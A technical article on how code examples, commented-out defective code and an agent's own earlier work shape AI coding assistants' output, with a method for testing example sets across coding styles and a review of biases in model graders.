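Researchers took 1,000 Python files with a known defect, removed the defective lines and put them back nearby as a comment. Two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, then filled the gap. Each ran with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that have since been superseded. The comment raised the number of defects in the new code by 21 to 25 percent on average, depending on the assistant and model. The largest increase was 58 percent, from 416 defects to 658, when Copilot ran with Claude and the comment was three lines below the gap. Only about a fifth of the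 original defects were security vulnerabilities, and many of the rest concerned maintainability.

Placement also mattered in Copilot, where a comment below the gap raised defects by 44 to 58 percent, while one above it usually raised them by about 10 percent. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models, so the cause is probably the way Copilot builds its prompts. The assistants also did more than copy the comment word for word. When Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each defective passage, the remaining half still increased defects wherever it was placed.

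Putting a "Vulnerable" tag around the comment had no consistent benefit. With GPT-4o, the tag reduced the average increase in Copilot from 23 to 15 percent but raised it in Cursor from 25 to 32 percent. An instruction not to refer to the commented-out code reduced the number of defects by at most 22 percent. Deleting the comment is simpler and safer, and the repository's history still has the old code.

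A clearer warning didn't work well either. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) showed five models from 2025 a piece of insecure code, said it was insecure and told them not to write anything like it. They compared this prompt with a written list of security requirements, such as validating all input, and with security instructions that each model had written for itself. The ten tasks covered different weaknesses and four programming languages. The table shows the percentage by which each prompt reduced the total severity of the weaknesses.

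| Model | Bad example with warning | Written requirements | Model's own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 50 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 40 | 59 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 43 | 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 14 | 40 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 50 | 65 |

The bad example helped every model somewhat but was always the least effective of the three. In JavaScript, the number of programs with at least one weakness rose by 5.6 percent on average and by 26 percent for o4-mini. GPT-5's JavaScript programs also passed 77 percent of functional tests instead of 97 percent.

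The comparison isn't entirely fair to negative examples, because the written requirements listed specific protections while the warning only labelled the code insecure. It didn't identify the faulty line or show the right way to write it. Pairing a wrong example with a right one and explaining the difference in a sentence might work better. But anyone who can write that sentence can give it to the model as a rule and omit the faulty code, which removes the risk of copying. The same problem appears in fine-tuning. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on vulnerable code with warnings around it reproduced such code about as often as models fine-tuned on the same code without warnings.

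### The agent's own earlier work

An agent also produces examples as it works. Every action and result goes into its context, so by the tenth similar task the context contains nine of its own solutions.

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes this problem in Manus, a general-purpose agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. It then overgeneralised and sometimes made things up. Ji argues that a more uniform context makes an agent more brittle. The remedy was to vary slightly how the system recorded actions and results, for example by changing the templates, wording and order.

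The post gives no measurements and is about reviewing résumés, not programming, but something similar could easily happen to an agent that converts 20 files one after another. If the first converted file catches an error and continues, the other 19 may do the same, including the one that should have stopped. Varying the records around the code, or starting a new session every few files with the written rules and a checked example, makes more sense than randomly varying the code itself, which would break the house style. No published test measures how either approach affects coding style.

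Ji also recommends leaving failed actions and their error messages in the context, so that the agent is less likely to repeat them. This seems to conflict with the poor results for code labelled as bad. The difference may be that an error message shows what a specific action caused, whereas a label such as "insecure" only marks the code as bad. If so, the advice wouldn't extend to mistakes that produce no error message, such as a function that silently drops a missing price, because they look like successes in the context.

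### Preparing a repository for an agent

These results suggest a fairly short routine for anyone about to give an agent work in an existing repository.

1. Check which files the agent will read. Run a typical task once and list the files that the agent opened. Pay most attention to those that deal with the same part of the application and do the same kind of job. Also look for commented-out code near the place where the new code will go.

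2. Repair the nearest files first. Start with flaws that the new code could share. If the task involves file names, a path traversal bug in the neighbouring function is more urgent than a weak password check elsewhere. When replacing a style, finish one group of files before starting the next. Suppose there are three groups of three files, and agents will add code to all of them equally often. At the average rates in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, converting one file in each group would put about 21 percent of new code in the new style. Converting all three files in one group would give 96 percent there and none in the others, or 32 percent overall. The advantage is larger if most of the new work is in the converted group.

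3. State priorities in writing. For each place where the existing code is wrong or out of date, the instruction file should name the behaviour the team wants and say that it comes first:

```
New endpoints return identifiers as text.
This takes precedence over existing endpoints, some of which return numbers.
Reject file names that lead outside the upload folder, even if nearby code
accepts them.
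```

4. Turn rules into automatic checks where possible. The OpenAI team found that Codex copied existing patterns even when they were poor ones, and for a time its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. According to Lopopolo, they then wrote down a set of firm principles and had agents search regularly for code that broke them. They also built their own style checkers, with error messages that tell the agent how to fix the problem. Such a message reaches the agent just after it has made the mistake, so it doesn't depend on the agent remembering a rule from the start of the session.

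5. Ask for a separate review once the code is written. The request should name the flaws found in step 2, because the agent may have read the same files and copied them despite the rule.

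## Testing an example set across coding styles

A better way to test a new example set is to vary the style of the examples and the style the request needs independently. People usually test only on requests much like the examples, so they can't tell whether the examples make the code worse when a request needs a different style.

Suppose a team wants its examples to teach its log format. Its projects build lists with a loop, a list expression or `map`, and new code has to match the project it belongs to. The team could run this test:

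1. Collect 50 new tasks that involve building a list, with tests that accept all three styles.
2. Write three versions of each request that differ only in the last sentence, which asks for a loop, a list expression or `map`.
3. Prepare three example sets, one for each list style, with the same functions and the same log format in all of them.
4. Run every request with each example set, and once more with no examples. That makes 600 programs.
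5. Record whether each program passes its tests.
6. Record separately which list style it uses and whether it follows the log format.

Zhu and colleagues scored correctness and style separately. If the required style normally comes from surrounding code, the team should include a file written in that style in the prompt instead of naming the style.

The table shows the percentage of programs that use the requested style. The numbers are invented.

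| Style in the examples | Loop requested | List expression requested | `map` requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 96 | 94 | 90 |
| Loop | 98 | 24 | 14 |
| List expression | 30 | 98 | 20 |
| `map` | 38 | 32 | 96 |

Suppose about 90 percent of the programs pass their tests in every cell, but they reliably match the requested style only on the diagonal, where the examples already show that style. All three example sets would look harmless on pass@1 alone, but the weak style match in the other six cells shows that the examples don't generalise to requests for another style. The top row rules out the explanation that the model can't write these styles or misinterprets the request.

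The next step is to look at what the model wrote instead. These are the results for the examples with loops, again in invented percentages:

| Style of the program | Loop requested | List expression requested | `map` requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 98 | 74 | 82 |
| List expression | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| `map` | 0 | 2 | 14 |

Loops dominate every column, which means the examples override the request. Pass@1 can also be higher on the diagonal, where the requested style matches the examples, while adoption stays high. The model is then following the request but making more mistakes in a style the examples don't show, so adding an example of that style is more likely to help than a firmer instruction.

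In a good result, all nine cells are about as high as the top row. An example set that had no effect would produce the same table, so step 6 also records whether programs follow the log format. They should nearly always follow it when the prompt includes the examples and rarely when it doesn't.

The style of any code in the test material can also affect scores. *The Stylistic Blind Spot* presents BenchPrism, a tool that rewrites benchmarks in different coding styles. The rewrites changed models' scores by anything from a 14.92 percent drop to a 7.51 percent rise, enough to distort rankings. A team that tests its example sets on code in only one style could likewise choose the wrong set.

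### A failure that the average hides

If the test requests have the same mix of styles as everyday work, the most common style dominates the overall score. Here is another invented case:

| Requested style | Share of requests | Pass@1 without examples | Pass@1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| List expression | 30% | 82% | 90% |
| `map` | 10% | 82% | 30% |
| All requests | 100% | 82% | 84% |

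The examples seem to help, since overall pass@1 rises by two points. But requests for `map` now fail 70 percent of the time. One way this could happen is that the only `map` example comes from code that never needed a list:

```python
return map(to_price, items)
return list(map(to_price, items))
```

The first line returns a `map` object, which works if the caller only loops over it but fails a test that compares it with a list. The second line returns a list. A model that copies the first line uses the requested style but gets the answer wrong.

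If each style has equal weight, the average with examples is 70 percent, which reveals the problem. The team also needs enough requests in the rarest style. A random sample of 100 requests would include only about ten for `map`, with a margin of error of roughly 28 points. Fifty requests per style would reduce that to 13 points, so the test requests, like the examples, should be stratified by style.

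### How well models follow a requested style

The figures in the no-example row depend on the model and used to be much lower. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models on RACE, a benchmark that adds requirements such as naming, length and efficiency to coding tasks. Python names normally use underscores. When asked to use capitals inside names instead, most models struggled, and CodeLlama and WizardCoder complied less than 30 percent of the time. Some models also strongly favoured `for` loops over `while` loops.

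Zheng and colleagues call this preference bias. They also include results on length, in which compliance fell by nearly 15 percent for most instruction-trained models when the limits became stricter. These results are weaker evidence of a preference than the comparison of the two naming styles, because a limit of 20 lines is harder to meet than one of 40 whatever style a model prefers.

RACE also gives a reason to write new test tasks. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on the answers to four existing benchmarks. After eight passes through the data, it solved over 85 percent of the problems in each benchmark but followed style requirements less well than before. A model that has memorised a published solution may also reproduce its style, which a tester could then wrongly attribute to the examples in the prompt.

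In *Out of style*, Munson, Ting and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example could teach a model to restyle existing code. Their benchmark, CSB, includes tasks such as turning loops into list expressions. Each prompt had an instruction and one carefully chosen example. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests and the percentage that also had exactly the expected changes.

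| Task | StarCoder, passed | StarCoder, passed with expected changes | Code Llama, passed | Code Llama, passed with expected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops to list expressions | 61 | 36 | 72 | 41 |
| Variable names, Python | 81 | 29 | 80 | 32 |
| Variable names, Java | 25 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Adding docstrings | 85 | 83 | 15 | 13 |
| Moving repeated code into a method, Java | 27 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

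Models often passed the tests by leaving the code unchanged. In other cases they made the right change and then altered lines they should have left alone. In one Java program, Code Llama correctly renamed `numofsock` to `numOfSock`, but it also capitalised `a` and `b`.

Munson and colleagues detect both failures by comparing the lines that the model added and removed with those in a reference edit. Any missing or extra line counts as an error. An equally good edit with a different variable name would fail, so the table probably understates what the models could do. The method is still useful for a team that asks a model to restyle old code, provided someone looks at the mismatches.

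Later models are far better, but they still struggle to meet several requirements at once. Zhong and colleagues used 30 style instructions that a program can check. Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, followed a single instruction on 88.77 percent of everyday programming tasks. It followed all five on 46.75 percent, the best result when one prompt contained all the instructions. If the model had followed each of the five independently at the single-instruction rate, it would have followed all five on about 55 percent of tasks, so the later instructions may have been harder, or the instructions may have interfered with each other.

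Giving the instructions one at a time, with a revision after each, improved compliance but broke more programs. With five instructions, pass@1 fell by an average of 9.31 percent, compared with 5.76 percent when all five were given at once. These figures overstate how hard ordinary style rules are to follow, because Zhong and colleagues had removed instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed over 90 percent of the time without loss of correctness.

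The 2026 agents that Zhu and colleagues tested nearly always followed a single written rule, even when all the existing code went against it. It is therefore reasonable to expect a no-example row close to 100 percent with a current model and one clear style request. If it is much lower, the request needs fixing before the examples.

### Ways to measure style

A short program can use the syntax tree to label the list style in step 6:

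```python
import ast

def list_style(code):
    found = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
        if isinstance(node, (ast.For, ast.While)):
            found.add("loop")
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ListComp):
            found.add("list expression")
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Call) and getattr(node.func, "id", "") == "map":
            found.add("map")
    return found.pop() if len(found) == 1 else "unclear"
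```

The function returns "unclear" if it finds none of the styles or more than one. It will mislabel a program that builds its list some other way and uses a loop only to print it, so a person should check a sample of the labels. If many programs are labelled "unclear", leaving them out could hide an effect of the examples.

Linters, programs that check code against a list of rules, save the work of writing such a function. Zhong and colleagues started from Ruff, a Python linter with more than 800 rules, and wrote their own checks only where no rule existed. Linters work well for things like line length or the number of branches in a function. They can't check whether code fits a particular project unless someone has written a rule for it, and code that passes every rule may still be incorrect. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a comparison of open code models, the model that solved the fewest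 problems had the best score for code structure.

Simple counts are the easiest measure to use and can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. *Style2Code* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) describes code with 34 numbers, including the average name length, the number of return statements and whether there is a docstring or a `try` block. A team could calculate these with and without its examples and look for large differences. Counts per line are harder to interpret if the length of the programs changes too, as it did in Bohr's experiment. Combining all 34 numbers into one similarity score would make it hard to see a change in the one feature that matters.

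A person or a model has to grade features that depend on meaning. A model is faster, but the code's style can influence its judgement. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether programs were correct, then replaced the variable names with random letters and asked again. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on Python programs.

| Grader | Correct programs, original names | Correct programs, random names | Wrong programs, original names | Wrong programs, random names |
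|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 87.3 | 63.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 84.3 | 63.5 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 69.0 |

The new names made all three graders more likely to call a program correct, whether it was or not. Moon and colleagues found that longer names had a stronger effect. GPT-4o accepted 86.5 percent of correct Java programs, but only 59.8 percent when a comment misdescribed the task. Asking the graders to write test cases first did not remove these biases.

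An example set that leads a model to write longer names could therefore score higher with a grader without improving the code. The graders in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem isn't limited to them. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 graders, including reasoning models, and found all of them sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers.

A grader's verdict can depend on its prompt as well as on the code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had graders choose the better of two pieces of code. Adding a distraction to the prompt, while leaving the code unchanged, reduced a GPT-based grader's accuracy on unit tests from 77.46 to 62.51 percent. They recommend repeating comparisons with the two answers in the opposite order.

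Using a different model as the grader may just replace one bias with another. In *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs*, Kotzbauer asked ten models which of two equivalent Python snippets would run faster. In all 92 pairs, the more idiomatic snippet was slower. Every model was confidently wrong about nearly all the pairs in at least one group of idioms, but the groups differed from model to model.

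Model graders can do well on narrower questions. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that a model and automatic checks agreed closely on whether code followed specific instructions. So it makes sense to run tests for correctness, use a program to label style where possible, and ask a model only specific questions about the rest. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores some of its rules with an automatic check first and uses a model for the ambiguous cases. The grader shouldn't see which example set produced the code.

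### Why one example set is not enough

Even with accurate labels, the first table could mislead if each row came from a single example set. Three other functions with loops might have given quite different numbers, as happened when Zhu and colleagues moved the same number of examples to other files.

If a team tests *k* example sets with *n* runs in total, divided equally among them, the standard error of the average score is

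$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between sets, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between runs with the same set. Suppose they are 4 and 10 points. A run could be a batch of 16 programs, each with an 80 percent chance of passing, since chance alone gives the score of such a batch a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 runs in all, the standard errors are:

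| Example sets | Runs per set | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 |

With one example set, the standard error cannot fall below 4 points, however many runs the team adds. Dividing 100 runs among ten sets, instead of using one set for all of them, reduces the standard error from 4.1 to 1.6 points.

The team doesn't need to know either standard deviation in advance. It can calculate the average score for each of the ten sets, take the standard deviation of those averages and divide it by the square root of ten. Here, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, which again gives 1.6.

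This applies to general questions, such as whether examples with loops make a model ignore requests for `map`. If the team has already chosen one set and only wants to know how well it works, all the runs should use that set, and the term for differences between sets no longer applies.

Test tasks need variety for the same reason. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the uncertainty in a benchmark score into a part that shrinks with more attempts per task and a part that shrinks only with more tasks. For code, the second part can be much larger. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between attempts at the same task, so ten attempts at one task are about as informative as single attempts at 1.0 to 1.6 different tasks. Treating all ten as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models,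 calculates standard errors that account for this repetition and notes that they can be more than three times the usual ones.

Running the same tasks with and without examples makes the comparison more precise, because hard tasks lower both scores. Suppose pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points in both conditions, and the correlation between conditions is 0.8. With 50 tasks, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.7 points. If each condition used a separate group of 50 tasks, the standard error would be 6.0 points.

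*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) classes the model, the scoring method and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) as choices whose effects don't average out. More runs with one model can't show how another will respond to the same examples, so a team should repeat at least a small version of the test when it changes models.

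### Symptoms and likely causes

When problems turn up in everyday use, a small change to the examples can often show whether the examples are responsible. Suppose every new download function tries three times before giving up, as the one in the prompt does. Three is a common choice, so the model may have chosen it without the example. If the team changes the number in the example to seven and new functions start trying seven times, the example is the source.

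| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Names or constants from an example appear in unrelated code | The model copies from an example that closely resembles the request, or all the examples share the value | Change the name or number in the example and see whether the output changes with it |
| The code handles errors that can't occur | Every example catches errors, or the model does so by default | Run the request without examples, then with an example that has no error handling |
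| Unrelated tasks get the same structure | The examples come from one author or project, or an agent is imitating its own earlier work | Replace one example with a relevant one that has a different structure, or start a new session |
| Scores swing widely between draws | The sets differ in relevance or style, or there are too few runs | Compare the swings with chance: ten runs per set at 10 points each give about 3 points |
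| Pass@1 holds steady but users of one style complain | The examples for that style are missing or faulty | Score each style separately, with at least 50 requests for each |
| The examples seem to have no effect | They match the model's default, or nearby code outweighs them | Try examples in the opposite style, with and without the nearby code |
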